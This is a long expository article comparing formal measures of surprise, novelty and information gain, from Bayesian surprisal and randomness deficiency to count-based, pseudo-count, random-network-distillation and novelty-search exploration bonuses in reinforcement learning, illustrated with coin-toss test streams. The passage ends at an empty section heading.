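# Measuring Novelty and Information Gain: Which Kinds of Surprise Track Useful Structure

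## What a measure of novelty is for, and the concepts it needs

Measures of novelty, surprise and information gain are formulas that score an observation by how far it departs from what an agent has seen, expected or believed. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses what to do next, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the measures to explain what people attend to and remember, and engineers build them into learning machines to guide exploration.

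An agent has to choose what to look at because it has time for only a small share of its options. A laboratory with money for ten experiments may have thousands of candidates, and a robot with an hour of battery can enter only a few of the rooms in a large building. A numerical measure of how much the agent would learn from each option would help it choose.

Researchers have proposed many such measures and have not settled on one. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) counts 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. It gives the example of someone who opens the curtains and sees fresh snow after a forecast of warm sunshine. They may be surprised because they expected something else, or because they now have to trust the forecast less. One wrong forecast can violate an expectation but barely reduce trust if the forecaster has a long record of accuracy.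 Stating this difference exactly takes some vocabulary from probability and information theory.

### Beliefs and how they change

Most of the measures treat probability as a degree of belief. A probability of 0.7 for rain describes how confident the agent is, and an agent with better instruments may assign a different probability to rain on the same afternoon. Modirshanechi and colleagues formalise this as a subjective model of the world, in which the agent assumes that its observations come from a process with hidden parameters, such as the chance of snow given the season and the forecast, and spreads its belief over their possible values. The real environment may not work as the agent assumes. Two agents can therefore be surprised to different degrees by the same event, even if neither has reasoned badly.

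An agent's distribution of belief before an observation is its prior, and its distribution afterwards is its posterior. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation. Suppose a drawer holds an ordinary coin and a coin with heads on both sides, and the agent takes one without looking, so its prior is 1/2 for each. It tosses the coin and sees heads. Heads had a probability of 1 with the two-headed coin and 1/2 with the ordinary one, so the posterior probability of the two-headed coin is 2/3, whereas tails would have reduced it to 0.

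Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, and entropy is the average surprisal:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and the two-headed coin has 0 bits. Entropy is also a lower bound on the average number of bits needed to tell someone the outcome, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a study of how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

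The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same possibilities. For a prior p and a posterior q it is

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

and it equals zero only when the two are identical. In the drawer example, seeing heads moves the agent's beliefs by about 0.08 bits, while seeing tails moves them by a full bit. The order of the two distributions matters. If one swaps prior and posterior in the case of tails, the divergence becomes infinite, because the posterior gives no probability at all to a coin that the prior took seriously.

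### The complexity of a single string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then halts. Unlike entropy, which is defined for a probability distribution, it is defined for a single string, without reference to what else might have occurred. A string of a million zeros has very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line loop can print it. The first million binary digits of π also have very low complexity because a short program can compute them. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

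Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program even ten bits shorter than the string. No general procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string, so anyone using the idea in practice has to substitute a compressor or a trained model, which may miss patterns.

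### Uncertainty that data can and cannot remove

An agent deciding where to look benefits from knowing whether looking will reduce its uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible. They compare asking whether a coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary settles the question about the word, while even the best model of the coin yields only probabilities. They add that the distinction may not matter to an agent that must predict immediately, but it does to one that can postpone its decision or collect more data.

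Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that calling uncertainty "reducible" leaves open what could reduce it. Two classes of object may overlap too much to tell apart when the agent records one feature of each, but separate cleanly once it records a second. The uncertainty looked irreducible only because the agent had fixed in advance what it would measure.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example involving two machines and one hidden bit. The first machine prints fair coin flips unrelated to the bit, and the second prints the bit itself. The agent must predict the second machine, but all its data come from the first. A million observations leave its uncertainty unchanged, yet a single look at the second machine would remove it. Young concludes that reducibility depends on both the uncertainty and the kinds of observation available to the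 agent, and splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only a different source of data would remove. In practice the boundary is gradual. If a small fraction of the ordinary data comes from the informative source, the agent does learn, but the number of samples it needs grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. Defining reducibility relative to the available observations seems right for an agent whose whole problem is choosing between sources.

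### Turning a measure into a motive

A score changes nothing until the agent acts on it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, designers usually write a reward for the task, such as points in a game. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe the trouble with relying on it alone: where rewards are scattered thinly, the program mostly fails to learn the behaviour its designers wanted. The usual remedy adds an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself from some measure of novelty or surprise:

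total reward = task reward + weight × intrinsic reward

In a game that gives no reward until the player opens a distant door, a program with only the task reward gets no signal from its early wandering. Adding a small bonus for each unfamiliar room rewards the program for continuing to explore. Setting the bonus's weight to zero restores the original program, and setting it very high produces one that neglects the task.

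Aubret and colleagues distinguish intrinsic reward from reward that arises inside the body. An animal that searches for food because it is hungry has an extrinsic motive, even though hunger is internal. A student has an intrinsic motive when doing mathematics homework out of interest rather than for the grade. Formally, the task reward is a fixed function of what happens in the environment, while the intrinsic reward depends on the agent's history, so the same room can give a large intrinsic reward on the first visit and almost none on the fiftieth.

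When a novelty measure is used as a reward, errors in the measure affect how the program behaves. For example, a program rewarded for whatever it fails to predict may stay in front of a screen of random static, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

### Four test streams

Measures are easier to compare on examples small enough to work by hand. The examples here are four sources of bits, which the agent observes one bit at a time.

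- (a) The constant stream is always 0.
- (b) The fair-coin stream records flips of a coin that the agent knows to be fair, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails.
- (c) The unknown-bias stream records flips of a coin whose probability of heads the agent does not know. Its prior is uniform, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start.
- (d) The keyed stream comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long run of bits. Without the seed, it looks like stream (b).

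In both streams (b) and (c), the agent gives probability 1/2 to the first bit being 1, but it gives different probabilities to a run of 1s. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) illustrates this difference with two forecasters who both put the chance of tails on the next toss at 1/3. One believes that the coin has a fixed 1/3 chance of tails on each toss. The other believes that the coin lands the same way every time, with a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. The first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a probability of (1/3)^10, while the second gives it 1/3. Similarly, ten 1s in a row have a probability of 1/1024 in stream (b) but 1/11 in stream (c), where an early run of 1s is evidence that the coin favours them.

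After seeing n bits of stream (c), of which h were 1s, the agent assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being a 1, so seven 1s in the first ten bits give 8/12, or 2/3. The typical error in its estimate of the bias shrinks as 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives this rate for coin tossing and many other problems. Even an agent that knows the bias perfectly cannot be certain of the next toss, unless the coin always lands the same way. Stream (c) therefore mixes reducible and irreducible uncertainty, while stream (b) has only the irreducible kind.

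The keyed stream is the output of a pseudorandom generator. Cryptographers require that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell such a generator's output from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Finzi and colleagues describe a working design that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a secret key, which is the seed, and outputs the results. A 128-bit seed allows about 3 × 10³⁸ streams, too many to try one by one. Yet a million bits of such a stream have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program containing the seed prints all of them. Whether the stream counts as random thus depends on the observer's computing power.

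The construction assumes that one-way functions exist, since pseudorandom generators cannot exist without them. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and Quanta Magazine has reported that none of the functions now in use has been proved one-way. Such a proof would also settle the P versus NP question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. That question was still open in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the computing theory blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's refutation of a related conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, in October 2026 leaves the assumption in place because its algorithm speeds up one family of logic problems but not NP problems in general, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains.

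A widely used cryptographic standard contained something close to a keyed stream. The US National Security Agency supplied the numbers behind a set of elliptic curves adopted in 2000 and did not explain where they came from. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), that its model Claude had traced them to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reimplemented the procedure to check the claim. (The standard calls the published numbers "seeds", but here they are the output and the clock reading is the seed.) Anyone could now reproduce numbers that had looked arbitrary for 26 years. Unlike stream (d), these numbers depended on a weak secret. The clock readings date from 1997 and 1998, and two years contain only about 63 million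 seconds, few enough for a computer to try them all.

### What to ask of a measure

If an agent uses a measure of novelty to decide how to spend its time, the measure should be low for what the agent already knows, such as stream (a) after the agent has watched it for a while. It should also be low for what the agent can never learn, which includes stream (b) and, for any agent without the seed, stream (d). It should be high for what is learnable and worth learning.

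"Learnable and worth learning" combines two requirements, and either can hold without the other. The telephone directory of a distant city is learnable, but almost nobody gains by memorising it. The seed of stream (d) might be very valuable to an eavesdropper, who cannot work it out. The bias in stream (c) is learnable in every case, but it is worth knowing only to someone who will use it, for example by betting on the coin. Learnability depends on the source and the agent's abilities, while worth depends on the agent's goals, and a formula that uses only predictions and observations has no term for those goals.

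One can reply that an agent seldom knows its future tasks, and that general knowledge tends to be useful later. Aubret and colleagues defend intrinsic rewards partly on this ground, since knowledge and skills learned without a task in view can make new tasks easier to learn. This argument is about averages, so a single observation can still teach an agent a lot without helping it with any task. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure, doesn't account for whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. Young proves a stronger result for an agent with a definite prediction to make: the observation that reveals most about the hidden state of the world can be worthless for that prediction.

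## Improbable events and surprising events

The simplest measure of surprise is improbability, which surprisal puts on a scale of bits:

s(x) = −log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the agent gave x beforehand. An outcome with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with probability 1/1024 carries 10 bits, and a certain outcome carries none. The logarithm makes the surprisals of independent events add up, so 20 flips of a fair coin carry 20 bits.

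Any particular sequence of 20 fair coin flips has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, which is a surprisal of 20 bits. This is true of both twenty heads in a row and HTTHTHHTTTHHTHTHHTTH, but most people would find the run of heads astonishing and forget the mixed sequence at once. If licence plates carry four random digits, every plate has a surprisal of 13.3 bits, yet a random plate surprises nobody. One reply is that the plate changes none of the observer's beliefs, so its information gain is about zero. In *What Makes Something Surprising*, Baras and Na'aman give other examples of improbable facts that surprise nobody, including the exact distance between your face and the screen, the number of specks of dust on your desk, and the fact that their own abstract has exactly 190 words.

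Martin Smith takes the opposite view in *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising*. The title refers to the opening of Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, and Smith agrees with Guildenstern's reasoning there that each throw is as likely to land heads as tails and so should cause no surprise. Even so, an agent needs a way to tell when to inspect the coin.

Grouping outcomes seems to help distinguish surprising events from merely improbable ones. As Lange (2008) pointed out on the website AskPhilosophers, twenty heads is as likely as any one mixed sequence but much less likely than ten heads and ten tails in some order. There are 184,756 sequences with ten heads, so an agent that records only the number of heads gives ten heads a surprisal of 2.5 bits, against 20 bits for twenty heads. But the surprisal formula doesn't determine how to group the outcomes. Strict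 alternation of heads and tails also contains ten heads, so this agent would score it at 2.5 bits, although Bostrom (2002) reasonably counts alternating sequences as surprising in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter on why the universe permits life.

### Comparing an outcome with its alternatives

In 1948 Warren Weaver proposed a surprise index that compares the probability of what happened with the probabilities of everything that might have happened:

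S(x) = Σ p(y)² / p(x)

The sum over all possible outcomes y is the expected probability, which is the average probability of the outcome that occurs. If an event has one chance in a million and there is only one alternative, the expected probability is almost exactly 1, and the index for the rare event is about a million. *A surprising result about surprise index*, a post on John D. Cook's website, gives the example of counting a random person's legs. The index is about 1 for two legs and large for any other number.

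When all N outcomes are equally likely, the expected probability and the probability of whatever occurs are both 1/N, so the index is 1 for every outcome, however large N is. This works well for the licence plate, since all 10,000 plates are equally rare. Every sequence of 20 flips also has an index of 1, including twenty heads.

Grouping by the number of heads changes the result, as it did for surprisal. The expected probability is then 0.125, which gives twenty heads an index of about 131,000 and strict alternation an index of 0.7. Without grouping, any formula that uses only the outcomes' probabilities must give all 1,048,576 sequences the same score. To single out twenty heads, a measure must also use information about either what else might have produced the sequence or what pattern the sequence has.

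### Rival explanations

Bostrom quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote that 1,000 heads in a row would make us change our "system of chances" for the penny. Bostrom objects that Ramsey does not explain what about the run should change our minds. Paul Horwich offered an explanation in *Probability and Evidence* (2016, first published in 1982). He notes that surprise cannot consist only of violated expectations, because an explosion of the moon would surprise us even if we had never considered the possibility. He proposes that an event is surprising when it is improbable on our assumptions and much more probable on a rival assumption that is not itself too improbable. The event then gives us reason to doubt our assumptions.

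Suppose an agent gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a coin's having two heads, and otherwise takes the coin to be fair. A two-headed coin always produces twenty heads, while a fair coin does so once in 1,048,576 attempts. By Bayes' rule,

odds for the two-headed coin = (1 / 9,999) × 1,048,576 ≈ 105

so the agent should now favour the two-headed coin by about 105 to 1. The odds pass even at the fourteenth head. In the mixed sequence the second flip lands tails, which rules the two-headed coin out.

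The same reasoning explains two cases that Bostrom describes. One person wins a lottery with a billion tickets, and another wins three lotteries with a thousand tickets each. Both had one-in-a-billion luck, but only the triple win looks suspicious. Suppose there is a small probability r that somebody rigged the draws, and that the cheat was equally likely to favour any ticket holder. In the large lottery, the cheat could have favoured any of a billion people, so the odds of rigging stay at about r once we know who won. If the same thousand people entered all three small lotteries, the triple win raises the odds to about a million times r.

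The result depends on the prior. If the agent had given the two-headed coin a prior probability of one in a trillion, twenty heads would still leave the odds at about a million to one against it. Bostrom makes the same point about a thought experiment by Peter van Inwagen, in which you must draw the shortest of 1,048,576 straws or die, and you draw it. Van Inwagen concludes that someone rigged the draw in your favour. Bostrom agrees, provided that rigging was not too improbable beforehand and that there was only one draw.

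Allowing for the rival has the odd effect of lowering the surprisal of twenty heads. The agent with the 1-in-10,000 prior gives twenty heads an overall probability of about 1 in 9,900, nearly all of it from the two-headed coin. The surprisal is therefore 13.3 bits, while the mixed sequence still has 20. Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation*, finds a related problem in Horwich's wording. If a rival with a reasonable prior makes an event likely, the event cannot be extremely improbable overall. The problem is less serious if "improbable" means improbable on the agent's working assumption, here that the coin is fair.

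Baras raises a harder case for Horwich. A die that lands 5555555555 suggests that the die is weighted, but it is harder to name a rival hypothesis for 3535353535. We could imagine a magician who controls the die and likes that sequence, but we could equally imagine one who likes 1642346124, and then every sequence would be surprising. Horwich excludes such rivals by requiring a prior that is not negligible. Baras replies that Bayes' theorem then already gives us reason to believe in a particular rival, and calling the event surprising adds nothing. This is a serious objection to philosophers who treat surprise as an independent reason to seek an explanation. It matters less for an agent that only needs to know when to doubt its model. The difficulty for such an agent is that it must have thought of the rival and given it a prior before the event.

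Harker (2012) argues in *A Surprise for Horwich* that the definition misses important features of surprise. Baras illustrates the objection, which George Schlesinger also made, with a die that we have proved to be fair. Ten fives in a row would still astonish us, perhaps more than before the proof, although no rival hypothesis remains. Baras answers that the feeling of surprise is different from the need for an explanation. A lottery winner feels surprised without any reason to suspect foul play, and after a thousand heads the next head surprises nobody, although the run still needs explaining. Baras and Na'aman later argued that surprise is fitting when a fact is unexpected and significant to the person, which accounts for the lottery winner's surprise. Significance depends on what the person cares about, so it can't be calculated from probabilities alone.

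### Patterns as short descriptions

The two magician hypotheses differ in description length. There are about 60 million possible sequences of ten die rolls, so specifying an arbitrary favourite takes 25.8 bits, while "alternate 3 and 5" takes far fewer. If a rival hypothesis's prior probability halves with each bit of its description, the hypothesis that the magician likes 1642346124 loses as much in prior probability as it gains by predicting the sequence.

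Randomness deficiency builds this charge into a formula. For a string x and a model P it is

d(x) = log₂ 1/P(x) − K(x)

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x for a computer that already has P. For n fair flips the first term is n, so the deficiency is the string's length minus its complexity. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, work out the two extremes. A string of n zeros has a deficiency close to n when n is large, while actual coin flips almost always have a deficiency near zero. The chance that fair flips show a deficiency of k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

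Vitányi and Li also interpret the deficiency as a comparison of hypotheses. Up to a constant, it is the logarithm of the ratio of x's probability under a fixed alternative to its probability under P. The alternative is a universal distribution, which gives each string a probability of about 2 to the power −K(x), and so gives higher probability to strings with short programs. This resembles Horwich's account with a single all-purpose rival, except that the agent no longer has to think of the two-headed coin in advance. The arithmetic is similar too. A prior of 1 in 10,000 subtracts 13.3 bits from the 20 bits the flips provide, leaving 6.7, and 2 to the power 6.7 is about 105.

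The test streams show how much the result depends on P. An agent that mistakes the constant stream for fair flips finds a deficiency of nearly a million bits after a million zeros. Once it expects zeros, the deficiency disappears. The fair-coin stream almost never produces a large deficiency, however long the agent watches. According to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), the probability that the deficiency ever exceeds m bits in a random sequence is at most 2⁻ᵐ, for a version of complexity suited to unfinished strings. In the unknown-bias stream, the agent's model already allows for a biased coin, so it gives twenty 1s a probability of 1/21, which is only 4.4 bits of surprise.

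The keyed stream shows the main practical weakness. A million of its bits have a deficiency of nearly a million, but an agent without the seed cannot detect it. A compressor gives only an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity, so finding a short description proves that a pattern exists, but failing to find one does not rule a pattern out.

The measure also includes a constant that depends on the programming language, which is negligible for a million flips but can exceed the quantity being measured for twenty. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, illustrate deficiency with a string of 30 zeros, which they shorten to the 18 characters of "Print thirty zeros". This compares characters with bits. At five bits per character, the phrase would take 90 bits, so the saving would appear only for longer strings. For a sequence as short as twenty heads, the measure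 works only if the agent already has a compact code for repetition.

### Describing an event with what the observer knows

People do have compact codes for repetition, and for much else. The cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles built a theory of surprise on this fact. Dessalles (2011), in *Coincidences and the Encounter Problem*, defines the unexpectedness of an event as

U = C_w − C

where C_w is the complexity of generating the event, given how the observer believes the world works, and C is the complexity of describing it with everything the observer knows. He uses the example of a car's odometer reaching 66666. The world has to set five digits separately, which takes 5 × log₂ 10 bits. An observer needs only one digit and an instruction to copy it. The instruction costs the same on both sides, so the difference is 4 × log₂ 10, or 13.3 bits. A reading of 67426 has no such short description,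 and its unexpectedness is about zero.

Every random four-digit license plate has a surprisal of 13.3 bits, and most take as many bits to describe as to generate. A plate showing your birth year takes fewer bits to describe, for you and for others born that year. Dessalles thinks a theory of surprise should predict this dependence on the observer. He derives that the unexpectedness of a chance meeting is at least the complexity of the place minus the complexity of the person. Running into a close colleague in an obscure Guatemalan village is very unexpected because the village takes a long description and the colleague a short one. Distance matters only indirectly, since a big foreign airport may have a shorter description than a backyard in a nearby suburb.

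The theory does not require a rival hypothesis in advance, but explanations still affect the score. Dessalles discusses two women who drowned themselves on the same morning a few kilometres apart. If they had planned it together, one cause would produce both deaths, so C_w would fall and the deaths would seem less of a coincidence. Telepathy would also link the deaths, but it is too hard to believe to reduce C_w.

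Dessalles (2008) replies to the computability objection on his website *SimplicityTheory*, which he updated in February 2026, that the theory uses a version of complexity with limited resources, which is computable. He also concedes that it is not always clear whether part of the calculation belongs to generation or description, but holds that moving it leaves the difference between the two unchanged. Researchers still have to decide which descriptions an observer has available. Unless they do this before asking people how surprised they are, they can easily find a short description for whatever people found surprising.

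### An experiment with lottery tickets

Maguire and colleagues chose their compressor before running their experiment. They define surprise as randomness deficiency, scaled by length, and argue that people feel it when they see a pattern where their model predicts noise. The definition also covers broken patterns, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 followed by 86. The 86 is surprising because a model that predicts counting gives the new sequence a very low probability, even though the sequence still has a short description.

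The Irish National Lottery drew six numbers from 45, which gives 8.15 million possible combinations, so each carries 23.0 bits of information. The compressor encodes the steps between successive numbers, with short codes for small or repeated steps. It used 12 bits for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and an average of 30.9 bits for 624 real draws. The researchers bought two randomly generated tickets, which the compressor encoded in 31 and 30 bits. They hid each ticket among four decoys they had selected for shorter codes, between 15 and 29 bits, and asked 130 students to rank each set of five by how likely each was to be the real ticket.

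Random guessing would have picked the real ticket 20% of the time. The students ranked it first 64% of the time for one ticket and 66% for the other, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.965 with code length. This is good evidence that people use patterns to judge where a sequence came from, but weaker evidence about surprise, because the researchers deliberately avoided the word and asked about likelihood. The results also don't rule out Horwich's account. The students did not know how the decoys were produced, and any student who suspected that someone had chosen them for their patterns would have had a rival hypothesis. Maguire and colleagues say that their approach and the Bayesian one are equivalent in the limit.

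The compressor also misses patterns that people can see. It uses 33 bits to encode the first six square numbers, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, which is more than it uses for an average draw. Someone who recognised the squares could describe them in far fewer bits.

Even a pattern that everyone recognises may be a fluke. Maguire and colleagues mention a cloud in the shape of a dog, which gives no reason to revise any belief about clouds. The 2⁻ᵏ limit shows how to allow for such cases. If a million people each flip a fair coin 20 times, about one of them should see twenty heads by chance. An agent that searches through N independent observations should therefore subtract about log₂ N bits from the largest deficiency it finds.

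## Novelty as difference from past experience

Surprisal depends on a probability that the agent assigned in advance, whereas novelty in the everyday sense depends on memory. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, call an observation novel if memory holds nothing close to it, and surprising if it contradicts a prediction. A locked car door is familiar, but it surprises a driver who has just pressed the unlock button. In an example from *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), you know that your flatmate has sent the fridge away for repair, so the kitchen without it is new to you but not surprising.

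Barto and colleagues suspect that surprise usually, "perhaps always", accompanies novelty, because an agent that constantly makes predictions will have predicted something else when it encounters something new. The kitchen example is an exception because the agent knew about the repair and could predict a scene it had never seen.

Xu and colleagues turned the distinction into two formulas for an experiment in which 12 people clicked their way through a network of 11 images, looking for a goal image. The novelty of an image is

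−log [(C + 1) / (t + 11)]

where C is how often the person has seen that image and t is how many images they have seen in total. An unseen image starts at 3.5 bits and reaches 6.8 bits after 100 views of other images. Surprise depends instead on the probability of the next image given the current image and the chosen button. Halfway through, the researchers secretly swapped two familiar images, which made them surprising without making them new. The distinction matters for explaining behaviour, since a later experiment, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, found that novelty-seeking predicted most participants' choices better than surprise-seeking did.

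### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus counts how often the agent has been in a state x, including the current visit:

bonus = β / √N(x)

With β set to 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain that the square root matches the rate at which uncertainty about a state's rewards and consequences shrinks. Uncertainty about the coin's bias in stream (c) shrinks at the same rate. They cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus no larger than a constant times 1/N fades too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

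Suppose the agent counts single bits in the test streams. After 10,000 bits, the bonus for the latest bit is 0.01 in the constant stream and about 0.014 in the fair-coin stream, so the agent gets little reward for watching either. If it counts blocks of 20 bits instead, it has seen 500 blocks. In the constant stream these are all the same, and the bonus has fallen to 0.04. The fair coin has more than a million possible blocks, and there is an 89% chance that none has yet repeated, in which case every block has earned the full bonus of 1. The keyed stream behaves like the fair coin. Whether random bits keep earning a large bonus therefore depends on what the agent counts as one observation.

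### Pseudo-counts

Frames of a video game resemble the 20-bit blocks, since few of them ever repeat exactly. Bellemare and colleagues therefore derived a count from a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible frame and can give a high probability to a new frame that resembles old ones. Let ρ be the probability of frame x before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability the model would give x again straight afterwards. If the model were keeping a tally, one more sighting would add 1 to the count of x and 1 to the total. This gives two equations for a pseudo-count N̂ and a pseudo-total n̂:

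ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving them gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a frame once raises the model's probability for it from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. The frame's surprisal is 5.6 bits in both cases, so the pseudo-count measures how much the model is still adjusting rather than how improbable the frame was.

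Pseudo-counts help on the test streams. In stream (b), a model that gives each side of the fair coin a fixed probability of 1/2 has ρ′ equal to ρ, so the pseudo-count is infinite and the bonus is zero. In stream (c), the agent's rule of (h + 1)/(n + 2) gives another 1 a pseudo-count of h + 1, so the bonus fades as the agent learns the bias.

Bellemare and colleagues also related pseudo-counts to information gain. They define prediction gain as log ρ′ − log ρ, using natural logarithms. When the density model is a weighted mixture of models, none of which lowers the probability of a frame after seeing it, they prove that

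information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N̂

and that prediction gain is also at most 1/√N̂. Here information gain measures how far the observation shifts the weights in the mixture. They conclude that a bonus of 1/√N̂ makes an agent explore at least as much as a bonus based on information gain would. The inequality works in one direction only. A high pseudo-count guarantees that the agent has little information to gain, but a low one does not guarantee that it has much, so the extra exploration may be wasted.

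The bonus was tested on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps and very few rewards. Most earlier programs scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the program with the bonus learned to navigate 15 rooms consistently.

According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the theory requires, among other conditions, that the density model's learning rate fall over time. A model that always moves its probabilities by the same fraction would keep adjusting to a frame it had seen a million times, and the pseudo-count would stop growing.

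The bonus can also favour the wrong activity when observations do repeat. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine whose alarm may sound once, at an unknown time, or never. The agent's first action commits it to one of two modes. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever sound, but the display stays blank. If it plays, the display keeps showing random digits and colours generated by a rule the agent already knows. The density model counts the four possible observations, starting each count at one. Viteri and colleagues prove that over any period of 64 steps or more, every strategy that maximises the total bonus skips the inspection.

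This happens because the square root makes a thousand visits to one observation earn less in total than 500 visits to each of two. Over 10,000 steps, an agent whose record is almost entirely blank earns about 199, while one that presses the same play button throughout earns about 337. The random display earns more although the agent has nothing to learn from it. The proof concerns agents that maximise this bonus alone, and over unlimited time both totals become infinite.

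### Imitating a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the density model with two neural networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, and turns each observation into a list of numbers. These numbers mean nothing in particular. The second, the predictor, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output, and its squared error is the bonus:

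bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. The predictor does well on inputs like those it has practised on and badly on others, so a large error marks an unfamiliar input.

If a predictor matched the target on every input, nothing would seem novel. Burda and colleagues checked for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit, and then measured the error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so the predictors had not learned to match the target on every input.

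Prediction error has several causes besides unfamiliarity. This design removes one of them, randomness in the target, because the target always gives the same output for the same input. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a program rewarded only by this bonus found more than half the rooms, and the best program that also received the game's rewards often found 22 of the 24 rooms. The bonus rose when the program picked up an object and when it lost a life. Both events were rare, and the bonus does not distinguish rare events that are worth repeating from those that are not.

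### Distance from stored experience

A program can also store its past and measure how far each new experience lies from it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used this idea in novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that breeds whichever candidates behave least like the others. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, among both the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries:

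novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. They tested it on simulated robots in a maze whose dead ends lead close to the goal. Selecting robots for finishing near the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, because the population gathered in the dead ends. Selecting at random solved it in 4. Novelty search solved it in 39, although it gave no reward for approaching the goal.

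The result depends on what "behave" means. Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by where it finished, not by its route, because the task was to reach a place. They write that the measure "must be fitted to the domain". If they had compared the robots' speeds or numbers of turns, the search would have collected robots that spun in unusual ways. They argue that the comparison with goal-seeking is fair because both methods use only the robot's final position. That seems right, but it also means the designers supplied a good deal of knowledge about the task before the search began. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) makes the same point about novelty search generally, and *Agent Spaces* (2021) notes that Lehman and Stanley embrace the subjectivity of choosing a measure.

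Reinforcement learning programs use similar measures within a single episode, such as one attempt at a game, and clear the memory before the next. This suits games that generate a new map each time, where familiarity with the last map says little about the present one. *Never Give Up* (2020) compares each observation with its nearest neighbours in the episode's memory and scores each neighbour's similarity from 0 to 1, with 1 for an exact match. The bonus is roughly one over the square root of the summed similarities, so if m neighbours match exactly and the others are far away, it becomes 1/√m, the ordinary count bonus. Another method, E3B, describes each observation by a list of features φ and pays

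φᵀ [Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI]⁻¹ φ

where the sum runs over earlier observations in the episode and λ is a small constant. The bonus is large when φ points in a direction that earlier observations rarely covered. If every location has its own separate feature, the formula reduces to 1/(N + λ), and *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) likewise describes E3B as approximating a count of positions in simple navigation tasks.

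The choice of measure also affects the training of language models. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) compares three novelty bonuses for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model learning to solve mathematics problems. The average score on five sets of problems was 45.6 with ordinary training and 47.3 with four times as much training. It was 47.4 with a nearest-neighbour bonus, 48.1 with a version of the E3B formula, and 48.9 with random network distillation. The first two bonuses compare only correct solutions, after an answer checker has discarded the wrong ones, including those that are novel.

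### Deciding which differences matter

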